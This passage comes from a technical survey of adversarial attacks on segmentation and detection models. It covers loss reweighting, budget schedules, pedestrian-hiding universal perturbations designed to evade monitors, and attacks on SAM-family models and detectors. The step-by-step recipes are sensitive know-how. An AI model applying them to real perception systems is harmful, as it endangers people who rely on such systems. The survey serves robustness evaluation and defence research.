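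Multiplying each gradient by $p_y$ reverses the imbalance. A's gradient magnitude becomes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B's becomes 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the correctly classified pixel now has about 9 times as much influence. This weight comes from Tsallis cross-entropy with $q = 0$. The other remedies also reweight the pixels, and differ mainly in how sharply they do so and whether the weights change during the attack.

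### SegPGD and CosPGD

SegPGD, the attack of Gu and colleagues, splits the pixels into those that are still correct, $P^T$, and those that are already wrong, $P^F$:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j \in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k \in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width, $L_j$ is the cross-entropy at pixel $j$, $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the number of steps. Misclassified pixels have no weight in the first step, but by the last step they have almost as much weight as correctly classified ones.

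Gu and colleagues found that keeping $\lambda$ at zero, roughly as DAG does, worked less well, because pixels the attack ignores can return to their correct label after a few more steps. A small constant $\lambda$ had a similar problem.

But the schedule brings back the original fault early. If the probabilities of A and B stayed the same, B would outweigh A once $\lambda$ passed 0.092, after about 55 of 300 steps. The split is also crude, since a pixel that is correct with probability 0.51 gets the same weight as one correct with probability 0.99.

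Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace the split with a smooth weight. It is the cosine similarity between the model's probabilities and the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$L = \sum_i \cos(p_i, e_{y_i}) \cdot L_i, \qquad \cos(p_i, e_{y_i}) = \frac{p_{y_i}}{\|p_i\|_2}$$

The weight is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each attack for 100 steps against DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC, with a budget of about 8/255. PGD reduced mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69%, and CosPGD to almost zero. CosPGD's gradient also changed direction less often from step to step, which matters in short tests. Under SegPGD, PSPNet appeared more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps but less robust after five or more. Under CosPGD, it already appeared less robust after three.

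Taken literally, the CosPGD formula requires differentiating the weight as well as the loss. With two classes, the product of weight and loss is largest when the true class has a probability of about 0.4, so maximising it would pull pixel B back towards its correct label. Anyone implementing CosPGD should check that the code treats the weight as a constant.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and masked cross-entropy

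Croce and colleagues proposed three other losses. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities $p$ and the one-hot label $e_y$:

$$L_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(e_y \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e_y)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has an upper limit. Its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $\frac{1}{2}p_y \log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$. This factor goes to zero as the pixel becomes more confidently wrong, so no pixel drops out suddenly. The correction is mild, though, with A influencing the gradient only about 1.5 times as much as B.

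Masked cross-entropy makes the sharpest cut:

$$L_{MCE} = \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_k u_k = y\right] \cdot L_{CE}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 while the pixel is correct and 0 once it is wrong. This is DAG's active set with cross-entropy in place of the score margin, and it has the same weakness: ignored pixels can flip back, so the attack may oscillate. The mask also disrupts methods that adjust the step size based on the loss, because flipping a pixel removes its term and lowers the total, as if the attack had lost ground. Croce and colleagues avoid this by applying the mask only when they compute the gradient.

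They expect the better choice to depend on the budget. With a large budget, the attack pushes misclassified pixels far from the decision boundary, where they rarely flip back, so the mask can safely exclude them. Many pixels stay close to the boundary when the budget is small, so the attack has to keep optimizing the pixels on both sides.

### Attacking mIoU directly

Both of those losses target pixel accuracy. An attacker cannot optimise mIoU image by image, because the score sums pixels over the whole test set before dividing. Croce and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound on mIoU that separates into per-image terms.

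For class $s$, let $N_s$ be the number of pixels that truly belong to it, $c_s$ the number of those that the model labels correctly, and $f_s$ the number of other pixels that the model wrongly labels as $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{c_s}{N_s + f_s} \le \frac{c_s}{N_s}$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy on class $s$. Averaging over the $K$ classes, and writing $c_{s,m}$ for the correct pixels of class $s$ in image $m$, gives

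$$\mathrm{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{c_s}{N_s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{c_{s,m}}{N_s}$$

Each correct pixel of class $s$ thus adds $1/N_s$ to the bound, whichever image it is in. The matching loss is masked cross-entropy divided by the size of the pixel's class:

$$L_{MCE\text{-}Bal} = \frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_k u_k = y\right] \cdot L_{CE}$$

The attacker takes $N_y$ from the training images to avoid using information from the test set. If the training data have 100 times as many background pixels as bicycle pixels, a correct bicycle pixel counts 100 times as much as a correct background pixel.

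The bound leaves out $f_s$, so the balanced loss does not directly reward predicting a class where it does not belong. It also reduces pixel accuracy less than the unbalanced loss does. When Croce and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model on VOC at 12/255, the balanced loss left an mIoU of 6.7% and an accuracy of 36.9%, compared with 10.3% and 31.5% for the unbalanced loss. The balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of any single attack in 15 of 18 combinations of model and budget.

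### TsallisPGD

Matyasko and colleagues published TsallisPGD in May 2026. It replaces cross-entropy with a family of losses:

$$L_q(p_y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at $q = 0$ it is $1 - p_y$. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{1-q}$. Because this weight comes from the loss itself, the problem with differentiating CosPGD's weight does not arise.

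With two classes a pixel's pull is proportional to $p_y^{1-q}(1-p_y)$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{1-q}{p_y} = \frac{1}{1-p_y} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_y^* = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

With more classes, this is the peak of the lower bound on the gradient, so it is only a guide to the real peak. The peak is at 0.75 for $q = -2$, 0.5 for $q = 0$, and 0 for $q = 1$. The attacker can therefore use $q$ to target pixels by their confidence.

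No single value of $q$ was best everywhere. On the adversarially trained models for VOC and ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, the value that lowered accuracy the most was 0.5 at a budget of 4/255 and fell to −1 at 12/255. Cityscapes did not follow this pattern. Matyasko and colleagues therefore change $q$ steadily during the attack. They tried six ranges on separate validation images, chose −2 to 1, and used it in every later test.

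The table shows what each loss does to pixels A and B in the two-class case, with CosPGD's weight held constant.

| Loss | Weight on the cross-entropy gradient | Pull of A ($p_y = 0.9$) | Pull of B ($p_y = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| SegPGD, first step | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.10 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last step | about 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| CosPGD | $p_y / \lVert p \rVert_2$ | 0.099 | 0.010 |
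| Jensen–Shannon | $\frac{1}{2}p_y \log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$ | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.10 | 0 |
| Tsallis, $q=-2$ (start) | $p_y^3$ | 0.073 | 0.000001 |
| Tsallis, $q=0$ | $p_y$ | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

TsallisPGD also ends with plain cross-entropy, but reaches it much later than SegPGD. If the probabilities of A and B stayed the same, B would overtake A when $q$ reached about 0.49, after roughly 250 of 300 steps. The schedule is still fixed in advance, and Matyasko and colleagues suggest that choosing $q$ afresh at each step might work better.

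### Which loss does the most damage?

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses in 21 settings: seven models on Cityscapes, VOC and ADE20K, each at three budgets. Every attack used 300 steps, one random start and the same method of controlling the steps, so the differences should come from the loss. The table shows each loss's average rank over all 21 settings, where 1 is the strongest attack. It also shows the pixel accuracy after the attack for two adversarially trained models, a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone on VOC and a PSPNet on Cityscapes.

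| Loss | Rank by accuracy | Rank by mIoU | VOC, 4/255 | VOC, 12/255 | Cityscapes, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 89.0 | 53.1 | 16.2 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 88.7 | 35.9 | 12.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 88.7 | 38.4 | 3.8 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 88.8 | 34.6 | 3.0 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 89.2 | 31.5 | 2.7 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 88.7 | 30.7 | 4.1 |

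On the VOC model at 12/255, 53.1% of pixels stay correct under an attack with cross-entropy, compared with 30.7% under TsallisPGD. The choice of loss matters less for a model without any defence. On an ordinary PSPNet for Cityscapes at 0.5/255, cross-entropy cuts accuracy from 95.3% to 5.3%, and TsallisPGD cuts it to 0.2%. With 300 well-controlled steps, even cross-entropy is enough to show that such a model is not robust.

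TsallisPGD is not always the strongest attack. Masked cross-entropy left lower accuracy than TsallisPGD on the adversarially trained Cityscapes model at 0.5/255 (26.2% against 27.3%) and 1/255 (2.7% against 4.1%). It was also stronger on the ordinary Cityscapes model at 0.25/255. CosPGD gave the lowest mIoU on the adversarially trained Cityscapes model at 0.25/255 and 1/255. Some other differences between attacks are too small to mean much, because when Croce and colleagues repeated their own attacks three times on the VOC model, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points.

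The results at a budget of 4/255 fit their explanation of when masking works. On the VOC model, most pixels stayed correct under every attack, and masked cross-entropy did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy.

The comparison leaves out the balanced loss, which is a serious gap for anyone who reports mIoU. On the same VOC model at 12/255, TsallisPGD reduced mIoU to 9.7%, while Croce and colleagues reduced it to 6.7% with the balanced loss and the same number of steps. On an adversarially trained transformer for ADE20K at 8/255, the figures were 7.6% and 5.6%. Nobody seems to have combined the two by weighting the Tsallis loss by class size.

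### EroSeg starts with the least certain pixels

In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (January 2026), Song, Zhou and colleagues present EroSeg, an attack that also chooses pixels by confidence, but in a different order. They argue that segmentation models use a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, so an attack should first flip the pixels the model is least confident about and then spread from there.

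At first it works only on correct pixels whose highest class probability is below $\tau_0 = 0.8$. The threshold then rises with each step $t$:

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \beta = 0.8$$

EroSeg applies masked cross-entropy to the selected pixels, with a weight of 0.7 for objects and 0.3 for background. On VOC, with a budget of 8/255, it reduced the mIoU of both DeepLabV3 and PSPNet to below 3% by the tenth step. It did more damage than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and the recent RP-PGD at every number of steps from 3 to 50.

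But the spreading phase is very short. Under the formula, the threshold is 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.996 after five. From then on, EroSeg is almost the same as masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects. This weighting probably helps its score, since 20 of VOC's 21 classes are objects and mIoU counts all classes equally. Song and colleagues did not compare EroSeg with masked cross-entropy or the balanced loss, so it is unclear how much the order of the pixels contributes.

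EroSeg and TsallisPGD start with similar pixels, because with $q = -2$ the Tsallis gradient peaks at a probability of 0.75, which is inside EroSeg's first group. EroSeg then moves on to more certain pixels and TsallisPGD to less certain ones.

### Step sizes and a shrinking budget

An attack with a good loss can still fail if its step size is badly chosen. Basic PGD keeps the step size fixed, and a value that suits one model or budget may be too large or too small for another. Croce and colleagues and Matyasko and colleagues therefore use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adapts the step size as it runs.

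Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, use an alternative called projected Adam. Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, scales each value's step according to its recent gradients. They run it for 200 steps of size 2/255 and clip the perturbation back to the budget after each one. One version maximises cross-entropy, while the other minimises the cosine similarity between the model's raw class scores and the one-hot label.

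Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. The gradients were still informative, because a larger budget eventually brought accuracy down to zero. They therefore start with too large a budget and shrink it. For a final budget of 8/255 and 300 steps, the attack runs as follows:

1. It takes 90 steps with a budget of 16/255.
2. It clips the perturbation to 12/255 and takes another 90 steps.
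3. It clips the perturbation to 8/255 and takes the last 120 steps.

The final image stays within 8/255, so the comparison with other attacks is fair. On the adversarially trained VOC model, this schedule beat, for almost every loss, both 300 steps at a constant budget and three restarts of 100 steps each. The gain was largest at 12/255. Raising the total from 300 to 500 steps lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about another 0.1 points.

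These details can change the measured accuracy considerably. On the VOC model at 12/255, Croce and colleagues measured 45.3% under SegPGD and 56.6% under CosPGD, both with fixed steps. Matyasko and colleagues used APGD and the shrinking budget, and measured 35.9% and 34.6% respectively. Part of the difference for CosPGD may come from the code. Croce and colleagues had to write their own version, which they describe as using a sigmoid to convert each class score separately, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues use a softmax over all classes. A published claim that one loss beats another is therefore weak evidence unless both were run with the same optimiser.

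### Searching for the smallest perturbation

ALMA prox looks for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of pixels wrong. Its constraint on each pixel uses the quantity

$$d_i = \frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ at that pixel, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are its highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the lead of the true class, so $d_i$ is negative once the pixel is wrong. Dividing by the gap between the scores stops their overall scale from mattering. The attack then minimises

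$$\|\delta\|_\infty + \sum_i m_i \, P(w\,d_i, \rho_i, \mu_i)$$

$P$ is a penalty for pixels that are still correct, and $w$ scales all the constraints together. The numbers $\rho_i$ and $\mu_i$ control how strongly pixel $i$ counts, and the attack updates them as it runs. The weight rises on a pixel that stays correct and can fall on one that has flipped. ALMA prox is therefore another reweighting method, but with millions of separate weights that adapt during the attack. The mask $m_i$ removes unlabelled pixels and gradually drops the 1% that are hardest to flip, which the attack does not need.

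Each iteration of ALMA prox takes a gradient step to lower the penalties, then a proximal step to make the perturbation smaller. The proximal step amounts to clipping every value at a cutoff, much as PGD does. The tester sets the cutoff in PGD, whereas ALMA prox searches for the one that best balances shrinking the perturbation against keeping it close to its current values.

ALMA prox easily fooled the adversarially trained model that had seemed robust under DAG, but it does much worse against stronger defences. Croce and colleagues ran it for 500 steps on 160 VOC images and compared it with 300 steps of APGD on masked cross-entropy. They counted an image as robust if the attack could not make the model misclassify 99% of its pixels. The attacks performed similarly on an ordinary model. On their adversarially trained model, with a budget of 32/255, no images were robust to APGD, but 77%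 were robust to ALMA prox.

Halmosi and colleagues adapted such an attack to a fixed-budget test by letting it finish, then cutting any oversized perturbation down to 8/255. A perturbation that succeeds at 1/255 leaves most of the budget unused, and one that needed 20/255 may stop working after the cut. They still found ALMA prox worth including, because no attack was always the strongest across their tests of 22 adversarially trained models. They therefore ran ten attacks on each image and kept the worst result for the model.

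## Removing chosen regions from a segmentation map

An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has reason to keep all the other labels correct, since a map full of errors would alert anyone monitoring the system. Such attacks therefore start from a target map, the exact output the attacker wants, and alter the image to reduce the loss between the model's output and that map.

### Building the target map

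Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, built target maps in two ways. One is a static target, which uses the same map for every image. This suits a fixed surveillance camera. The attacker saves the model's output for an empty shop and uses it as the target, so the model keeps returning that output while burglars are inside.

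A dynamic target, which suits a moving camera, is built from the model's own prediction for each image. The attacker deletes one class from the prediction and gives each deleted pixel the label of the nearest pixel from another class. For example, a pedestrian's feet might be relabelled as pavement and the head as building. Neither method needs the true labels.

As a shortcut, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, gave each pixel in the removed region the model's second-ranked class for that pixel, which usually also fits the surroundings.

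The loss has to balance hiding the object against preserving the rest. Metzen and colleagues weight the two goals with a number $\omega$:

$$J^{\omega} = \frac{1}{|I|}\left\{\omega \sum_{i \in I_o} J_i + (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in I_{bg}} J_i\right\}$$

$J_i$ is the cross-entropy between the prediction at pixel $i$ and its target label, $I_o$ is the set of pixels to hide, $I_{bg}$ is the background, and $|I|$ is the total number of pixels. Pedestrians cover a small part of most street scenes, so an unweighted loss mostly favors leaving the image unchanged. With $\omega = 0.9999$, each pedestrian pixel counts 9,999 times as much as a background pixel.

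### One perturbation for every street scene

Metzen and colleagues attacked a fully convolutional network on Cityscapes images reduced to 1024×512 pixels. They computed one universal perturbation to hide all pedestrians:

1. Run the model on 1,700 training images with pedestrians and build a dynamic target for each.
2. Start with a blank tile of 512×512 pixels and repeat it side by side to cover the image.
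3. Add the tiled pattern to every training image and compute the gradient of the weighted loss. Pixels that already have their target label with a confidence above 0.75 drop out, so that they do not work against the rest.
4. Average the gradients over all the images and both tile positions.
5. Move each value in the tile by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip it to the budget of 10/255.
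6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the tile has had 60 updates.

With $\Xi$ as the tile, $m$ as the number of images, $R \times S$ as the number of tile positions and $g_{k,r,s}$ as the gradient for image $k$ at position $(r,s)$, each update is

$$\Xi \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\left\{\Xi - \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{mRS}\sum_{k,r,s} g_{k,r,s}\right)\right\}$$

Tiling and averaging are meant to prevent overfitting. A full-size pattern has as many adjustable values as the image, enough to fit quirks of the training images. The tile has half as many, and each value has to work in two places across 1,700 images. On the training images, the attack hid nearly all pedestrian pixels regardless of tile size, so its failures on new images came mostly from overfitting. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrians in new images but damaged more of the background.

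The table shows results on images that were not used to train the attack. For the static target, Metzen and colleagues used 2,975 training images and no tiling.

| Budget | Static target: pixels that match it | Dynamic target: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic target: background preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5/255 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10/255 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
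| 20/255 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

Some of the static matches are probably luck, because most street scenes have road at the bottom. A pedestrian pixel counts as hidden if it changes to any other class, even an implausible one.

Even with 86% of the background preserved, roughly 70,000 background pixels are wrong in an image of this size. Metzen and colleagues concede that a person who looked closely would probably become suspicious. Changing the weight $\omega$ only trades preserving the background against hiding pedestrians. The unweighted loss preserved 96% of the background but hid just 41% of the pedestrian pixels. Perturbations computed for individual images achieved both goals almost perfectly, so the weakness comes from using one pattern for every image.

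As a compromise, Chen and colleagues trained a network to produce a new perturbation for each image in a single pass. On Cityscapes, with perturbations limited to 10/255, the attack changed the labels of 74.7% of pedestrian and rider pixels as intended and preserved those of 91.4% of the other pixels. Inserting false pedestrians was easier (91.3% and 92.8%), while moving pedestrians was harder (67.7% and 88.7%).

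The universal pattern for hiding pedestrians also worked on CamVid, another set of street scenes, where it hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. The static pattern disrupted a different network, PSPNet, but did not make it produce the attacker's chosen map. PSPNet's IoU with the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, while its IoU with the attacker's target was only 9.5%.

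### Why a plausible map is harder to notice

In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) applied the nearest-neighbour method to ICNet, a fast network that processes the image at several scales. They chose it partly because Arnab and colleagues had found multi-scale models to be among the most robust. Using a separate perturbation for each image and a budget of 10/255, they removed the pedestrians from the segmentation map of one Cityscapes scene and the cars from that of another, leaving the other classes in place.

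Bär and colleagues mainly argue that a dynamic target is harder to detect in video than a static one. A static target reveals the attack as soon as the car moves, because the map stays the same while the scene changes. A dynamic target follows the model's real predictions, so the false maps change from frame to frame much as the true ones would. However, they illustrate the attack with single images and do not measure how often a monitor would miss it.

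Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested how well two existing automatic detectors identify attacked images. One checks whether predictions from overlapping crops agree, and the other redraws the scene from the predicted map and compares it with the input. They scored each detector by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 means perfect separation of attacked and clean images and 0.5 means guessing.

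When an attack on PSPNet ruined the whole segmentation map, the two detectors scored 0.90 and 1.00. When the attack relabelled only the moving objects, they scored 0.57 and 0.75. Nakka and Salzmann's detector, which compares the network's internal features with those typical of each class, scored 0.90 on the second attack. Testing a detector only on attacks that ruin the whole map will therefore overstate its performance.

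### How distant pixels change a label

The attack on moving objects in that test never touched the objects themselves. Nakka and Salzmann use two masks: $M$ marks the pixels that the attacker may change, and $F$ marks the pixels whose labels should change. The attacker minimises

$$\sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\left(y_j^{t}, f(X + M \odot \delta)_j\right) + \sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\left(y_j^{pred}, f(X + M \odot \delta)_j\right)$$

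where $y_j^t$ is the target label, $y_j^{pred}$ is the model's original prediction, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In an indirect attack the masks do not overlap.

This works because segmentation networks use context. Grey pixels are easier to identify as a car if there is road underneath, so network designers have made the prediction for each pixel depend on more of the image. PSPNet averages features over large areas and combines the result with the features at every position. PSANet and DANet use attention, which lets each position draw on features from all the others. DRN uses filters with gaps between their inputs, so that they cover a wider area. These designs help on clean images, but they also allow a perturbation on the road to affect the prediction for the car.

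To test the effect of distance, Nakka and Salzmann attacked 150 Cityscapes images that contained large vehicles, at 1024×512 pixels. They perturbed only pixels that belonged to static classes, such as road and building, and were at least a given distance from any moving object. The table shows the percentage of moving-object pixels that the network gave the nearest background label. The attack stopped once this percentage reached 90%.

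| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

FCN shares its backbone with the last three networks in the table, so the difference probably comes from how the networks gather context. FCN was the safest here, although PSPNet and PSANet are more accurate on clean images.

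Restricting the attack to small areas requires stronger changes. In the detection tests, perturbing all static pixels of an image for PSPNet took changes of up to about 8/255, while perturbing a few patches took about 28/255. With 95% of the static area left untouched, the attack still relabelled 44% of the moving-object pixels for PSANet, compared with 1% for FCN. (The paper prints exactly the same figures for PASCAL VOC, which looks like a copying error.)

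A defence that inspects or cleans only the pixels on a pedestrian would miss these attacks.

### Models that segment whatever the user points at

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, has no list of classes. The user clicks on a point or draws a box, and SAM returns a mask of the object there, made up of the pixels it gives a positive score. An attacker therefore has no wrong class to aim for and does not know where the user will click, so a perturbation that erases the mask for one click may fail for another.

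SAM processes the image once, in an encoder that never receives the prompt, and reuses the result for every click. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, attack only this encoder, $\phi$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2^2$$

They tested 589 objects in 100 ADE20K images, with one click per object. The table shows SAM's mIoU, which was 59.86% on clean images.

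| Budget | Perturbation computed for each image | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 16.71% | 58.98% |
| 2/255 | 11.63% | 45.09% |
| 4/255 | 9.42% | 20.08% |
| 8/255 | 7.33% | 11.24% |

Changing each colour value by a single step (1/255) ruined most masks when the attacker computed the change for that specific image, but the universal perturbation had almost no effect at that size.

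*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) attacks the masks instead. It gives SAM many random prompts for each training image and merges the resulting masks into one that covers everything SAM can find. The loss pushes scores below zero inside this merged mask and above zero outside it, so that SAM treats objects as background and background as objects. Another loss term concentrates the perturbation in fine texture, which SAM relies on more than shape.

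A universal perturbation made from 100 COCO images cut SAM's mIoU on its own SA-1B dataset from 77.21% to 2.46% with point prompts and from 89.41% to 9.22% with box prompts. Box prompts are generally harder to attack, probably because a box already marks the object's extent.

These attacks make SAM fail on everything, which is less selective than hiding one pedestrian. A user will notice the failure when they click on a visible dog and get an empty mask.

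### Video and text prompts

SAM2, SAM's successor for video, takes a prompt on the first frame and then follows the object. It stores the prompt and keeps features from recent frames in a memory bank, so it can recover from a single misleading frame. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that DarkSAM removed 98% of SAM's accuracy on two video datasets but only 22% of SAM2's.

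UAP-SAM2, a universal attack, divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each. It aims to turn the object's mask into background, move the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame, and make the features of consecutive frames differ so that the model's memory causes errors. (Minimising theDOCUMENTED formulas for the last two aims would have the opposite effect because of their signs, so the code is worth checking before reimplementing the attack.) At 10/255, it reduced the smallest SAM2 model's mIoU to 34–42% on three video datasets, compared with 43–52% for the best competing attacks. SAM2 averaged above 76% on clean data, so it kept about half of its accuracy under the attack.

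SAM3 accepts text. Given "yellow taxi", it decides whether the image contains one and then segments every instance. Wang, Zhang and Yang (August 2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, focus on how it scores each candidate mask:

$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p)$$

Here $\sigma(\ell_i)$ is the confidence in candidate $i$ and $\sigma(p)$ is the probability that the concept is present. Both lie between 0 and 1, so if the presence probability falls to 0.5, no candidate can pass the threshold of 0.5 that Wang and colleagues use, however good its mask. Lowering the presence probability also makes an attack less conspicuous, because finding no taxi in an image is a normal result.

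The UCD attack lowers the ten highest scores, shrinks the top three masks, reduces their overlap with the clean masks, and distorts the encoder's features. It uses 100 training images with up to four phrases each. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, it cut mask average precision across five datasets from 59.43% to 18.73%. With a limit of 4/255, precision fell only to 56.73%.

The presence probability was a poor target by itself. Attacking it instead of the combined score left average precision at 57.34%, while attacking the candidates' confidence left it at 37.45%. Feature distortion was the most important loss term. GRAT, an older attack on SAM, reduced average precision to 21.76% under the same conditions, so the parts designed for SAM3 lowered it by about three more points.

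*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) presents AdvPCS, an attack designed to make one perturbation work for clicks, boxes and text. AdvPCS generates several variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases, shifted points and enlarged boxes, and trains the perturbation against the variants that SAM3 detects most confidently. It pushes the presence scores towards a probability of 1% and gives box prompts five times the weight in one term of its loss. For video, it also makes SAM3's memory change from frame to frame in a different direction than on the clean video.

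With a perturbation budget of 10/255, on video from the dataset that supplied the training images, SAM3's mIoU with text prompts fell from 68.48% to zero. On YouTube-VOS, it fell from 85.29% to 6.29% with point prompts, but only from 88.28% to 39.62% with box prompts.

The two SAM3 studies disagree about how strong UAP-SAM2 is. Wang and colleagues found it nearly harmless, with average precision at 56.82%, but it cut average mIoU on still images from 81.65% to 11.58% in the AdvPCS tests. The metrics and budgets differ, but the amount of training probably matters more. Wang and colleagues gave every attack about 200 updates, while the settings for AdvPCS and its competitors imply about 22,500, so a universal attack that looks weak may only need longer training.

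SAM3's memory can also carry an error into unaltered frames. Wang and colleagues added their image-trained perturbation to the first frames of 15-frame clips and scored only the clean frames that followed. Perturbing the first frame lowered average precision on the next 14 by 4 points, and perturbing the first 14 lowered it on the last frame by 10.4 points. Tests on video should therefore include the clean frames that follow a perturbation.

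## Making detected objects vanish, appear or change class

An attacker can also choose a detector's output in advance. The target is a possibly empty list of boxes with class labels, rather than a target map. The TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradient) attacks of 2020 combine such a list with the detector's own training loss. They do not depend on region proposals, so they work on one-stage detectors as well as on Faster R-CNN.

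### Four goals from one update rule

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, write each step as

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x'_t} L^*(x'_t, O^*; \theta)\right)\right]$$

This is PGD with a detection loss. $O^*$ is the list of objects that the attacker treats as true, and $L^*$ is the loss measured against it. Subtracting the gradient's sign moves the detector's output towards $O^*$, and adding it moves the output away. In the table, $L$ is the full training loss (objectness, box position and class) and $O$ is the list of real objects.

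| Goal | Loss components | List treated as true | Change to the image before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | All three | The real objects | $+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L(x', O)$ |
| Vanishing | Objectness | Empty | $-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L_{obj}(x', \emptyset)$ |
| Fabrication | Objectness | Empty | $+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L_{obj}(x', \emptyset)$ |
| Mislabelling | All three | The same boxes with new classes | $-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L(x', O^*)$ |

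If the list is empty, the correct objectness for every candidate box is 0, and the loss becomes

$$L_{obj}(x', \emptyset) = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} \log(1-\hat{C}_i)$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness of candidate $i$ and $S$ is the number of candidates. A vanishing attack lowers this sum until no candidate passes the detector's confidence threshold. A fabrication attack raises the same sum.

The original paper, *TOG*, used the full loss for every goal. For vanishing on YOLOv3, this makes no difference because the position and class terms cover only boxes matched to an object, and the target list contains no objects. For fabrication, *TOG* raised the full loss against the detector's own clean output, which is almost the same as the later untargeted attack. That loss also rises when real objects disappear or their boxes shift, so objectness alone is a better choice for an attacker who specifically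 wants phantom objects.

### One photograph under each attack

Chow and colleagues show a photograph of a person on a bicycle. SSD300, a one-stage detector that takes 300×300-pixel images, finds both objects in the clean image. In their mislabelling attacks, they targeted either the most likely wrong class for each object or the least likely one.

| Attack | What SSD300 outputs |
|---|---|
| None | Person, bicycle |
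| Untargeted | Some wrong output, which the attacker does not choose |
| Vanishing | Nothing |
| Fabrication | Many confident boxes with no object in them |
| Mislabelling, most likely class | Dog, horse |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | Bus, bus |

The untargeted attack affects different images differently because missing objects, false boxes and wrong labels all raise the loss. When Chow and colleagues ran it on Faster R-CNN with four other photographs, the model detected only false objects in three of them and nothing in the fourth, which showed two cats.

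### What the attacks did to mAP

The 2020 tests used the full test sets of PASCAL VOC and COCO, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and 10 iterations. "D" and "M" stand for the YOLOv3 backbones Darknet53 and MobileNetV1. The table gives mAP in per cent, and its last two columns are for the most and least likely wrong classes.

| Detector and dataset | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most likely | Least likely |
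|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
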